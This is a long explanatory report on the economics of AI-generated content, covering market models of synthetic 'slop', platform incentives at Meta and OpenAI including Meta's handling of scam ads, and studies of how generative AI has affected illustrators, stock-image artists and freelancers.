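In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how bad goods can drive good ones out of a market. Buyers of used cars often can't tell a sound car from a "lemon", so they offer what an average car is worth. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, so buyers offer less, and more owners of good cars decide not to sell.

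The same can happen to content if viewers can't tell human work from AI work and give every item the attention that an average one deserves. Take the creator who earns $10 for work of quality 1 and spends $8 making it, and suppose AI work has half the quality. If a share h of all items is human work, average quality is 0.5 + 0.5h, and a human creator's profit is:

$10 × (0.5 + 0.5h) − $8 = $5h − $3

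Human creators break even when 60% of the items are human work. Below that share, they lose money and some leave, which lowers the average for those who remain. AI producers earn the same income but spend only 80 cents, so they stay until only AI work is left. If viewers could see which items people had made, human creators would go back to earning $10.

The used-car argument is weak for songs and jokes in a social media feed. A car buyer discovers the fault after paying thousands of dollars, but someone watching a dull video can leave within seconds, and the recommender system records the exit. The argument is more convincing for material that people can't judge even after reading it, such as medical advice or invented news.

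Cheap content can also do harm through its volume. Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu built an economic model, published in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, in which AI tools gradually improve from poor to expert. According to the University of Florida's *"AI slop" hurts consumers and creators. But high-quality AI could help both* (2026), middling AI hurts consumers and professionals because novices post so much barely acceptable work that it congests the recommender system and makes good work hard to find. Once the tools are good enough, consumers get better content from novices, and professionals can use AI to improve work that was already good. Zou says the problem would disappear if consumers could clearly identify professionals' work, because they could go straight to it.

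As the amount of poor content grows, a filter must become more accurate to keep the same share of good items in what users see. Suppose a filter lets through 90% of good items and 10% of poor ones. With 100 good items and 100 poor ones, it passes 90 good and 10 poor, so 90% of what users see is good. If the number of poor items rises to 10,000, the same filter passes 90 good and 1,000 poor, and only 8% is good. To get back to 90%, the filter would have to let through just one poor item in 1,000, a hundredth of the original rate.

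This kind of harm depends on users having limited attention and on filters making mistakes, since a user with a perfect filter would never notice the surplus content.

### AI's dependence on human work

In the calculations so far, the quality of AI work doesn't depend on what people do. But AI models learn from human work, and several economists argue that this partly protects human creators.

Li's version, in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?* (2024), has people either create something themselves or use AI. Creating brings a benefit R at a cost C. Using AI costs only c, but its benefit r(λ) rises with λ, the share of people who still create, because the AI model needs fresh and comprehensive training data. The two choices are equally good when:

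R − C = r(λ) − c

Suppose creating something earns R = $10 and costs C = $8, while using AI earns r(λ) = $4 × λ and costs c = 80 cents, where λ is the share of people who create. At λ = 0.7, both options are worth $2. If more than 70% of people created, AI would be good enough that some of them would switch to it. If fewer did, AI would get worse and creating would pay better than using it. George Mason University's *What a seminal economics paper tells us about the future of creativity* (2024) compares the people who create with active investors, whom a market also needs. Li finds that people can still profit from creating even after AI has absorbed nearly all existing written knowledge.

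In the example, AI would be useless if everyone stopped creating, but a model already trained on decades of human work would still be useful. If that model were worth more than $2.80 to its users without new data, nobody would have a reason to create. Li's argument is therefore stronger for news, which goes out of date, than for pictures of dogs.

In *GenAI vs. Human Creators*, Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2025) model a platform that buys human work and also uses it to generate more with AI. They assume that x units of human work in one field let AI produce μx^γ new units in the same field or another. The exponent γ measures the AI model's capability and is between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of human work adds less AI output than the one before. If a platform needs 100 units, μ is 5 and γ is ½, then x + 5√x = 100, so the platform must buy about 61 units of human work and AI supplies the other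 39.

Ai and colleagues prove that no field of human work disappears completely, because the first few works in a field are the cheapest to make and the most useful to the AI model, so the platform always buys some. Creators in the example still lose 39% of their sales. The platform may also buy more of some kinds of work than users want, such as still images, which can help train a video generator. The paper also shows that buying through data brokers lowers both the platform's revenue and overall welfare, because creators learn from large public contracts what the buyers are willing to pay.

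If each creator's work improves the AI tools others use, creators are tempted to let others do the work. Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Content Creation with Spillovers*, study how such a platform should divide attention among creators. Giving it all to the best item, or dividing it in proportion to quality, can leave creators with no stable levels of effort, because at least one can always gain by changing theirs. Ohayon and colleagues propose fixing each creator's maximum share in advance and making the reward within that limit depend on the quality of the creator's own work.

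In a simple example, two creators each choose an effort between 0 and 1. The quality of each one's work is their own effort × (0.5 + 0.5 × the other's effort). Each receives a share equal to half their quality, and full effort costs 0.4. If both make a full effort, each gets 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If one makes no effort, the other would get 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15 from a full effort, so neither works. Both outcomes are stable, meaning that neither creator gains by changing their effort alone. Ohayon and colleagues prove that their system always has a stable outcome that every creator likes at least as much as any other stable outcome, but creators may not reach it, as in this example when neither works.

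They also assume that other people's effort never makes one's own less worthwhile, but the experiment with illustrators suggests otherwise. Chen and colleagues found that AI assistance sharply reduced the return on sustained effort, so people may put in less effort as tools built on others' work improve.

AI models may also get worse by learning from AI output, which researchers call model collapse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) analyzes when this would leave society worse off. Without collapse, AI never lowers welfare. With mild collapse, it still helps with tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. If such a task is worth $10, AI costs $1 and collapse reduces the value by $3, society gains $6. Society can lose when AI takes over work that people would have done themselves and that models learn badly from their own output, a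 category the paper calls "poetry". AI can replace this human work and then get worse because it has too little of it to learn from.

Chaimanowong's ten-period simulation is close to the worst case, because each AI model learned only from the previous period's content. Developers can keep older human work in the training data and screen out AI output, though screening gets harder as the two become more alike.

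### Why a flood could help audiences

The best argument for cheap content comes from research on music. New music releases in the United States tripled between 2000 and 2008 as digital technology cut the cost of making and distributing music. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) estimates how much listeners gained, and the estimate depends on whether record companies can tell in advance which songs will succeed.

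Suppose people have written 3,000 songs, of which 30 would become hits, and companies can afford to release 1,000. If the companies can tell which songs will be hits, all 30 are already among the 1,000, and when costs fall they add 2,000 songs that few people want. If they can't tell at all, the first 1,000 include about 10 hits, and releasing the rest adds about 20 more.

Aguiar and Waldfogel model a company's forecast of a song's revenue as y′ = y + ν, where y is what the song will actually earn and ν is the forecast error. The company releases the song if y′ is higher than the cost T. If forecasts have no error, the songs added when T falls all earn less than the songs released before. If forecasts have errors, some of the added songs are among the biggest hits.

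To estimate the size of the effect, they used 2011 sales of digital songs in 17 countries and calculated how much listeners gain when the choice of music triples. The gain was nearly 20 times as large with realistic forecasts of which songs would succeed as with perfect forecasts. The ratio depends on how inaccurate the forecasts are, but they are certainly inaccurate. Industry observers say only about one new film in ten succeeds commercially, and the figures for books and music are similar.

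The success of AI content is hard to predict too, as the ranker's poor guesses in Meta's 50-email test showed. But Meta could find the winner by testing the emails on millions of people. Music listeners also need a way to find the hits. In *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, the benefit of more releases depends on consumers being able to "sift through the offerings". They apparently could in the 2000s, helped by internet radio and online reviews. Aguiar and Waldfogel note that independent labels and new artists accounted for a growing share of the best-selling music.

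A flood of AI songs could be far larger than the tripling in music releases, and a much smaller share of the songs could be hits. If one human song in 100 is a hit but only one AI song in 10,000 is, 1,000 human songs contain 10 hits and 100,000 AI songs add another 10. Listeners then have twice as many hits, but people or software have to sort through 10,000 songs to find each new one. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) finds that a tripling of monthly book releases since 2022 has so far raised consumers' gains "only modestly".

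The shortage of Shiba pictures might disappear if creators could post more. Chaimanowong allows each creator only one picture, so every extra picture of a Labrador replaces one of a Shiba. If each creator could post a hundred, an AI model that draws Shibas 10% of the time would supply plenty of them, and a good recommender system would show them to the people who want them. The shortage would return if the recommender system couldn't identify users' preferences.

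### Which assumptions can be measured

| Assumption | What depends on it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers can't see an item's origin | Whether AI work drives out human work as lemons drive out good cars | Ask people to tell human work from AI work |
| Viewers value labeled AI work less | Whether disclosure rules discourage AI use | Show the same item with and without a label |
| Ranking doesn't keep up with volume | Whether a flood hides good work or adds hits | Remove AI items from some users' feeds at random and compare satisfaction |
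| Searching is costly | How much users lose when they have to sift | Record how long users look before they settle on something |
| Attention is fixed | Whether AI items take views from human ones | Compare total viewing with and without extra AI items |
| Success is unpredictable | Whether more attempts produce better hits | Compare forecasts with results |

The viewers' discount is the easiest of these to measure from outside a platform. Lewis (2026) reports in *Selling Advice* that Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people and found that readers rated creative writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped to write it. The discount persisted across different kinds of writing and despite several attempts to reduce it. The experiments measured ratings rather than income, so they support the assumption of a discount but not the average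 of one half that Wu and colleagues chose.

Ranking quality matters most to the dispute between Zou's group and Aguiar and Waldfogel, and only platforms can measure it well. They can randomly change what users see and check whether people come back the next week. Outsiders can count the AI items in a feed, but they can't count the good items that the same users would otherwise have found. Search costs are also hard to measure. A platform can time how long someone scrolls, but the time alone doesn't show whether that person is struggling to find something good or enjoying the feed.

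Attention is limited by the 24 hours in a day, but people can spend more of those hours watching videos, or watch something that suits them better in the same time. Research described by Krass found that AI books took both revenue and top sales ranks from other books through sheer volume. The lost revenue is evidence that the books compete for readers' limited money or time, but the lost ranks are not, because one book can rise in a ranking only if another falls.

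## What platforms gain and lose from synthetic content

A platform earns advertising money when someone watches a video, whoever or whatever made it. But a person who spends a minute on an AI video usually gives up a minute of something else. The platform gains only if the AI video brings in more money than the alternative, costs less, or keeps people on the app for longer:

gain = extra ad income + savings on payments to creators − extra moderation costs − expected loss from people leaving

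Suppose a human video and an AI video each bring in $10 of advertising per thousand views. If the platform pays half to the creator in both cases, it gains nothing by showing the AI video instead. If it pays nobody for the AI video, it keeps an extra $5 per thousand views.

The loss from people leaving is harder to estimate. Meta took in $50.1 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, when more than 3.5 billion people used its apps every day, according to its *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). That is about 16 cents per person per day, or $57 a year. If AI videos raised this by 5%, or $2.85 a year, and each person who left would otherwise have stayed for ten years, each departure would cost the platform about $570. The platform would then lose money if the videos drove away more than one extra user in 200 each year.

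The extra ad income would show up within days, but the departures are easy to miss. Losing one user in 200 a year means losing about four in 10,000 over four weeks. If 1% of users would have left in that time anyway, reliably detecting the increase would take about a million people with AI videos in their feeds and a million without. Meta has enough users for such a test, but a short one can't capture losses that build up over years, or people who leave because their friends have stopped posting.

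Advertisers and human creators can leave too. Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta's ad revenue gains 26%* that Meta's partnership ads, which brands run with creators, grew 97% in a year to an annual rate of more than $15 billion. If cheap videos crowded those creators out of the feed, Meta could lose some of that income.

### Who pays to make the videos

The costs also depend on who runs the AI model:

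| Arrangement | Example | Who pays to generate the content | Who pays to moderate it and loses if viewers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI tool is separate from the platform | Someone makes a video with Kling and uploads it to YouTube | The user, or the toolmaker if it charges too little | The platform |
| The platform builds the tool in | An advertiser makes a picture with Meta's Muse Image | The platform, which may recover the cost through ad sales | The platform |
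| The tool has its own app but shares a platform's distribution | Someone makes a clip in Vibes and posts it to another Meta app | The toolmaker, here Meta | The platform that shows the clip, here also Meta |
| The tool supplies the whole feed | People watch AI videos inside Sora or Vibes | The company that runs the feed | The same company, with no human-made videos to fall back on |

A platform can benefit greatly when people make synthetic content with a tool it doesn't run. Facebook got 12 million views from the fake French coup video without paying to generate it or sharing any advertising income with the boy who made it. The harm to Facebook was mainly to its reputation.

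A platform that builds its own tool pays for the computing, but it can offer features that an outside company can't easily match. Muse Image, for example, draws on Instagram for social context, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*.

### Vibes, a feed of AI videos

In October 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that social media had gone through two eras. In the first, people saw posts from friends, family and accounts they followed. The second added posts from creators. He said AI would now add "yet another huge corpus of content", in effect a third era, and argued that recommender systems would become more valuable as the volume grew. This is plausible, and it suits Meta, which already has some of the world's largest recommender systems.

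Meta had launched Vibes, a feed consisting only of short AI videos, the month before. Zuckerberg said retention was "looking good so far" and usage was growing quickly every week. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said people were generating more than ten times as many images and videos in the Meta AI app as before Vibes. But that figure doesn't measure how much people watch, which is what earns a feed advertising money.

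By February 2026, Meta was testing Vibes as a separate app in countries such as Mexico and Brazil (Kata, 2026, *Meta Vibes*). Vibes now has its own app and website, though Meta says on a help page that they are not available everywhere. In September 2026, *Meta AI Vibes*, a guide by the AI video tool company Magic Hour, still listed it as a current product. Vibes has therefore lasted more than a year, but its popularity is unclear because none of these sources gives user numbers.

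Magic Hour also found no mention of a creator payment program on Meta's pages about Vibes. Not paying creators helps Meta's margins, but it gives mass producers little reason to post on Vibes when Facebook and YouTube may pay them. Slop producers probably make most of their money on other platforms.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI launched its Sora app in the fall of 2025, hoping to build a social network around AI videos. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January its downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, daily users peaked shortly after the launch and had more than halved before OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026.

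Sora's loss of about $1 million a day was about $1 per user at its peak of roughly a million daily users, and more than $2 per user after usage fell. Meta earned a worldwide average of about 16 cents a day per user, and much more from users in rich countries. At $10 per thousand ads, OpenAI would have had to show each remaining user 200 ads a day to cover a loss of $2 per user.

Sora's design probably made this worse. It encouraged ordinary users to make clips, and most posts on any platform get very few views. The cost of generating videos depends on how many people make, while advertising income depends on how many they watch. If a clip costs 50 cents to generate and 10,000 people watch it, the cost is 5 cents per thousand views, which advertising can easily cover. If ten people watch it, the cost is $50 per thousand views.

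Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* applied the old rule of thumb that 90% of users only watch, 9% edit or share, and 1% create. On this view, Vibes served the 90% who only watch, and Sora served the 9% who edit or share. The writer found Vibes "genuinely compelling" but soon tired of Sora's feed. This is only one viewer's taste, but it suggests that two feeds of AI videos can appeal to different people.

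Sora's closure is weak evidence that people dislike AI video, because OpenAI had other reasons to shut it down. OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding, business products and AI agents, where competition from Anthropic was growing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. Some people at OpenAI also worried that low-quality videos would damage its brand. The app had run into copyright problems, and AP (2026) reported that it had raised alarm in Hollywood. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters, but a source told Axios that the deal ended before any money changed hands.

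Sora's loss of users is better evidence of weak demand for the app than its loss of money. Half of its daily users stopped coming back within months, while AI videos on Facebook and TikTok were getting millions of views. Many people will apparently watch AI videos that appear in a feed they already use, but few will keep opening a separate app just to watch them.

### What Meta's results can't show

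Meta's advertising revenue was $63.06 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 26% from a year earlier. This growth is not good evidence that low-quality synthetic content is profitable for Meta, or even that it hasn't driven advertisers away.

Advertisers clearly aren't leaving Meta in large numbers. Its advertising revenue, which is the number of ads shown multiplied by their average price, grew 26% in the third quarter of 2025. Impressions rose 14% and the average price rose 10% (1.14 × 1.10 ≈ 1.25). Meta attributed the higher price mainly to better-performing ads, which had increased demand from advertisers. In the third quarter of 2026, the price per ad rose 23% in the United States and Canada, according to Rijo.

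But Meta's revenue could have grown 26% even if slop slightly reduced it. If slop had driven away advertisers who would have supplied 2% of the revenue, growth would have been almost 29% without it. If slop had instead raised revenue by 2%, growth would have been less than 24% without it. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how much Meta earns from ads next to AI content and what the same users would otherwise have watched.

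The fall in Meta's profit has little to do with slop either. Operating income dropped 37% because Meta took a $9.89 billion charge to settle claims over harm to teenagers. Without that charge, operating income would have risen about 11%. The settlement also shows how long a platform's choices can take to affect its accounts.

### Scam ads: income against enforcement

The best-documented case of a platform weighing income against enforcement is Meta's handling of scam ads. On November 6, 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents in an article reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its revenue that year, about $16 billion. According to another document, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of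 fraud.

These sums cover ads for scams, illegal casinos and banned medical products, whether made by people or by AI, so they don't measure earnings from AI slop. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months.

Meta estimated that it showed 15 billion higher-risk scam ads a day. Together with the $7 billion, this implies that it earned about $1.28 per thousand of these ads.

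Its systems banned an advertiser only if they were at least 95% certain of fraud. To see what such a threshold implies, let p be the probability that an advertiser is a scammer, R the ad income lost by banning it, H the harm to the platform from keeping a scammer, and L the additional cost of banning an honest business. A ban pays when:

p × H > R + (1 − p) × L

If R is $100, L is $1,000, and a scammer costs the platform $1,000 in lost users and fines (H), a ban pays once p is above 55%. With the same R and L, the threshold is 95% only if H is about $158. A platform might also choose 95% because it is very afraid of banning honest businesses, so the threshold alone doesn't prove indifference to fraud. H includes only the platform's own losses, so it leaves out the money victims lose unless a court or regulator makes the platform pay for it.

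Meta charged likely scammers below the threshold more for their ads, a policy it called "penalty bids". This could raise or lower its revenue. Suppose a suspect bids $8 per thousand impressions, an honest rival bids $7, and the system subtracts $2 from the suspect's bid. The rival wins and pays $6, the amount of the reduced bid. Without the penalty, the suspect would have won and paid $7, so Meta loses $1. If the suspect bids $10, it still wins but pays $9 instead of $7, and Meta gains $2. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

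In the first half of 2025, according to one document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta estimated that the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, so the limit was less than 4% of that income. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta also planned to gradually reduce the share of its revenue from ads for scams and banned goods, to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

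### Lawsuits and the European finding

Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, far less than the income at stake. Since the Reuters articles, public authorities and consumer groups have tried to raise that cost by suing the company. The attorney general of the U.S. Virgin Islands accused Meta of deliberately profiting from scams (Reuters, *Meta is sued by US Virgin Islands over ads for scams*, 2025). In April 2026, the Consumer Federation of America sued on behalf of Facebook users in Washington, D.C. (Consumer Federation of America, 2026), and Santa Clara County in California sued in May (Wagner, 2026). In October, Rhode Island filed a suit alleging that Meta had also helped create scam ads (Stanciuc, 2026).

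Meta told Quartz (2026) that it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the previous year and would fight the Santa Clara suit. It has already won some cases. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that a federal judge threw out a lawsuit over fraudulent real estate ads. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that another judge dismissed two proposed class actions alleging that Meta's AI tools had enabled stock scams that cost investors nearly $30 million. That judge held that federal securities law barred the claims, so the ruling leaves open whether the tools contributed to the fraud.

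The European Union could impose a much larger penalty. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It said Meta's failings included not properly assessing ads in which AI-made or manipulated public figures appear to endorse investments (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta firmly rejects the finding (Bot Mutiny, *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram*, 2026) and can still contest it.

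The maximum fine is 6% of annual worldwide revenue. For Meta, that would be about $15.5 billion if revenue continued at the rate of its latest quarter, nearly as much as the disputed $16 billion estimate for 2024.

### Promotion, tolerance or inability

Platforms may carry so much slop and fraud because they want it, because they tolerate whatever their ranking software promotes, or because they can't sort good content from bad at this scale.

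Meta promotes synthetic content through Vibes and its advertising tools, but there is less evidence that it wants slop in particular. By late 2025, Facebook was showing people twice as many same-day Reels (short videos published that day) as at the start of the year. This may favor producers who can post dozens of videos a day, but Meta presented the change as a way to keep recommendations fresh.

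Meta can also help scammers unintentionally through its advertising tools. In test ads submitted to Meta, Horwitz asked whether people wanted a 10% weekly return on their money. Meta's Advantage+ suite suggested ten variants with AI-generated people and lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Horwitz declined them, but his original ads reached more than 20,000 users.

Platforms have difficulty separating acceptable content from slop and fraud. Weedon and colleagues describe a "Slop Funnel", which places slop between harmless creative uses of AI and clearly harmful material such as child sexual abuse images. Platforms have the most trouble making and applying rules in that middle ground, where even professional editors disagree about what counts as slop. Fraud is easier to define but still hard to detect. Suppose 2% of a million new ads are scams, and a detector catches 90% of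 them but wrongly flags 2% of honest ads. It will flag 18,000 scams and 19,600 honest ads, so more than half of the flagged ads will be honest.

Meta has told a court that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). A platform can't stop every scam, but it may be able to stop many more than it does. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules, while the other 77% broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Better detection wouldn't have removed that 77%, but Meta could have rewritten the policy.

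Meta's experience in China is the best evidence of how much it could have reduced ads for scams and other banned content. In 2024, Meta calculated that such ads made up 19% of its $18 billion in revenue from Chinese advertisers. A special team roughly halved the share to 9% in the second half of the year, a reduction worth about $1.8 billion a year. Meta then paused the team's work and later disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

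Checking advertisers' identities would also help, because it doesn't require software to judge each ad. Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, or $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. In its tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29%, so most remained. Meta also showed some of the blocked ads more often in other countries instead.

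Tolerance best explains the evidence on scam ads. Meta did act against them, and did more when governments forced it to, but it limited how much revenue it would give up. Its ranking software made the problem worse without anyone at Meta having to choose that outcome. The software showed people more of what they had clicked on, so those who clicked on one scam ad were likely to see more.

The same explanation probably applies to much AI slop, though the evidence is thinner. *Meta Is Allowing Horrifying AI-Generated Videos of Adults Beating Children* (Christian, 2026) reports that these videos were going viral on Facebook in September 2026 and that Meta was removing few of them. Such videos are much easier to recognize as harmful than a dull recipe or a talking cat. But most slop is legal and some people enjoy it, so a platform may have honest reasons to leave it up. Slop is also hard to define,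 but that is a weaker excuse when one account posts hundreds of nearly identical videos a day, because a platform can count and compare uploads without judging their quality.

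## Effects on the work and income of creative workers

Generative AI can affect a book-cover illustrator in four ways. She may use it herself, for instance to fill in a background that used to take an afternoon. A publisher may generate a cover instead of commissioning one from her. People who used to look at her pictures online may look at AI pictures instead. An author who could never afford a $500 cover may pay her $100 for one that she can now finish in an hour with AI.

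An illustrator is displaced if she loses a commission or an audience to AI. Automating the background of her pictures doesn't displace her unless publishers then cut her fee or hire fewer illustrators, and the $100 cover is new work. These effects can occur together, so the number of covers can rise while illustrators earn less. A bookstore that generates an ad with Meta's tools displaces nobody if it would never have hired a designer.

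The size of the audience for AI-generated content matters most to creative workers who are paid per play or view. If a streaming service divides a fixed sum in proportion to plays, AI songs reduce human musicians' income only when people play them. AI songs with 5% of the plays would take 5% of the money, regardless of how many AI songs were on the service.

### Separating AI from other causes

Most studies look at how creative work changed after the release of an AI tool and compare this with the change in similar work that the tool affected less. Economists call the method difference-in-differences. Suppose freelance writers got 10,000 jobs a month before ChatGPT and 8,800 afterwards, while freelance bookkeepers went from 8,000 to 7,600. The bookkeepers' 5% fall suggests that clients were hiring less in general, so writers would have got about 9,500 jobs without ChatGPT. They got 7.4% fewer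 than that:

effect of AI = (8,800 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (7,600 ÷ 8,000) − 1 = −7.4%

This method works only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. Researchers check whether they changed at the same rate before ChatGPT's release, but a boom in writing work could still have ended that month by coincidence. The method also fails if AI affects both groups. If ChatGPT caused the bookkeepers' losses too, it caused the writers' full 12% loss, and the calculation understates its effect. If clients instead used their savings on writing to buy more bookkeeping, the bookkeepers did better than they would have without AI, and the calculation overstates the harm to writers.

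### Illustrators on Pixiv

In October 2022, an American company released the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at Japanese-style art and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv, the world's largest platform for anime and manga art, were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were. A comic character has to look the same in every panel, and the generator kept changing details such as clothing.

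Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this difference to measure how the launch affected people already on the platform. They followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists from April 2021 to March 2023. The two groups' uploads had moved together in the months before the launch. Afterwards, illustrators' uploads fell 10.1% relative to comic artists', with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 15%.

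The most productive illustrators reduced their uploads the most. Those in the top 1%, who had posted more than ten times a month, uploaded about 15% less. Those in the bottom half, who typically posted once a month or less, uploaded 7% more, perhaps because AI helped them with sketches. Illustrators who usually linked to sites where they sold their work posted 14.3% less, while the rest posted 9.4% less.

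Earlier studies of professional or featured artists found falls of 21% to 38%. Kim and colleagues reasonably warn that such figures exaggerate the effect on the average creator. But the average creator on Pixiv is a hobbyist, so the larger losses among productive and commercial illustrators are more relevant to livelihoods.

Illustrators also lost attention. Bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures to their own collections, fell by roughly 30% per illustration relative to comics. Some viewers may have switched to comics, in which case illustrators lost less than 30%. Viewers also bookmarked AI illustrations. New ones by established creators got about 63 bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for other new illustrations.

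The pattern across franchises suggests that competition from AI pictures caused part of the loss. Most art on Pixiv is fan art, and some franchises attracted far more AI pictures than others. The estimates imply that if AI newcomers posted one picture of a franchise for every two illustrations that people used to post, bookmarks per illustration fell about 45% further than in a franchise with no AI pictures. Uploads fell about 7% further, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

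Illustrators whose subjects attracted the most AI pictures tried to distance their work from those pictures by using fewer of the descriptive tags popular with AI users and drawing characters from more franchises.

Newcomers gained the most. Fewer than 0.5% of the established creators switched to using mainly AI, while illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90% of all AI content. The newcomers who relied on AI averaged 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

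Kim and colleagues measured uploads and bookmarks, so they can't say how much income anyone lost. Their data also end six months after the launch. Image models have since become much better at keeping a character consistent, so comic artists would probably be a poor comparison group today.

### A stock-image marketplace that let AI in

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) analyzes sales data from a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists buy. In December 2022 the marketplace began accepting AI images if sellers labeled them, but for copyright reasons it did not accept AI images featuring real brands. The study treats each of 1,841 search keywords as a small market and uses the 395 brand keywords as the comparison group. The data cover 3.28 million images by 62,124 artists.

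The newest estimates are from Goldberg (2026), *Generative AI & Creative Goods*. Where the marketplace allowed AI, the number of new images rose 136% and total sales rose 82%. Sales of images made without AI fell 28%, and the number of active artists who didn't use AI fell 29%.

For a market that used to sell 100 images, this means about 182 sales, 72 of images made without AI and 110 of AI images. AI added about four sales for every sale lost by images made without it. The market grew, but people working without AI got none of the growth.

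Sales of non-AI images fell by about the same proportion as the number of artists making them, so the artists who stayed sold roughly as much as before on average. Those who left bore most of the losses, although some may have switched to AI and done well. In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), Goldberg says the artists who left were probably less skilled. The average quality of non-AI images did rise by 2%.

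The marketplace charges the same for every image, so an artist's income depends directly on how many images they sell. When a customer pays $30 a month for ten images, an artist earns about $1 for each of their images that the customer uses.

In the 2025 version of the study, the harm was greatest in small markets, and AI produced almost all new images in some of them. More human artists left the market for pictures without people than the market for pictures with people. A recognizable person has to sign a release, which may be harder to arrange when AI generates the likeness.

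The estimates changed between versions. The 2025 paper put the rise in total sales at 39%, less than half the new figure, and the fall in the number of artists not using AI at 23%. It also found that variety had increased by about 30%, whereas Goldberg now emphasizes that AI images cluster around similar designs, which may limit their value to buyers. In both versions, AI expanded the market and pushed out human work, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

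Brand images are also an imperfect comparison. Before the change, an average of 82% of new images in brand markets sold, compared with 24% elsewhere. If artists who gave up on ordinary pictures switched to photographing Starbucks cups, the comparison would exaggerate the fall in human work. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not how often.

### Freelance work in the months after ChatGPT

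New technology affects work on freelance platforms before it affects ordinary employment. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that clients can stop hiring freelancers from one week to the next, while employment contracts are rigid and an employee's job combines many tasks, not all of which AI can do. Two well-known studies cover the first months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they are now dated.

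Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, a large freelance platform, up to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the number of jobs that writers, editors and proofreaders got each month fell by 2%, and their earnings fell by 5.2%, relative to freelancers in less affected occupations. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, released earlier in 2022, had almost the same effect on designers and artists. The average freelancer in the sample earned about $200 a month on Upwork, so a 5.2% loss would be about $10 a month.

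A strong record didn't protect freelancers from losing income, and the most successful may have lost the most. Hui says in INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* that each additional 1% of past earnings was associated with a further 1.7% fall in monthly income. That relationship can't hold across the whole range of earnings, because someone who had earned 60% more than a colleague would have lost all their income. The paper itself more accurately calls the evidence on top freelancers "suggestive".

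*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Hannane, Demirci and Zhu, 2025) counted the jobs that clients advertised. The data covered 1.4 million posts, according to The Decoder. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing, coding and other work that AI could easily automate had fallen 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Writing posts fell 30%, and software and web development posts fell 21%. Image generators reduced posts for graphic design and 3D modeling by 17%.

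The gap between 21% and 2% is smaller than it looks because Hui and colleagues measured jobs per freelancer, and only among people who still had an active profile in April 2023. If posts fall 21% and a fifth of the freelancers leave, those who remain get almost as many jobs each as before. Hannane and colleagues found that competition for the remaining posts increased, so departures can't explain the whole gap. Some freelancers may also have replaced lost jobs with work outside the platform, which wouldn't appear in either study's data.

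Both studies measured what clients bought from freelancers, but neither shows how much clients saved or whether they spent the savings on other human work.

### More recent evidence

*Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank paper, examines online job advertisements in the United States. By mid-2025, postings in occupations where AI could more easily substitute for workers had fallen by an average of 12% relative to those in other occupations with similar exposure to AI. The paper covers the whole economy, so the figure may be too high or too low for creative work.

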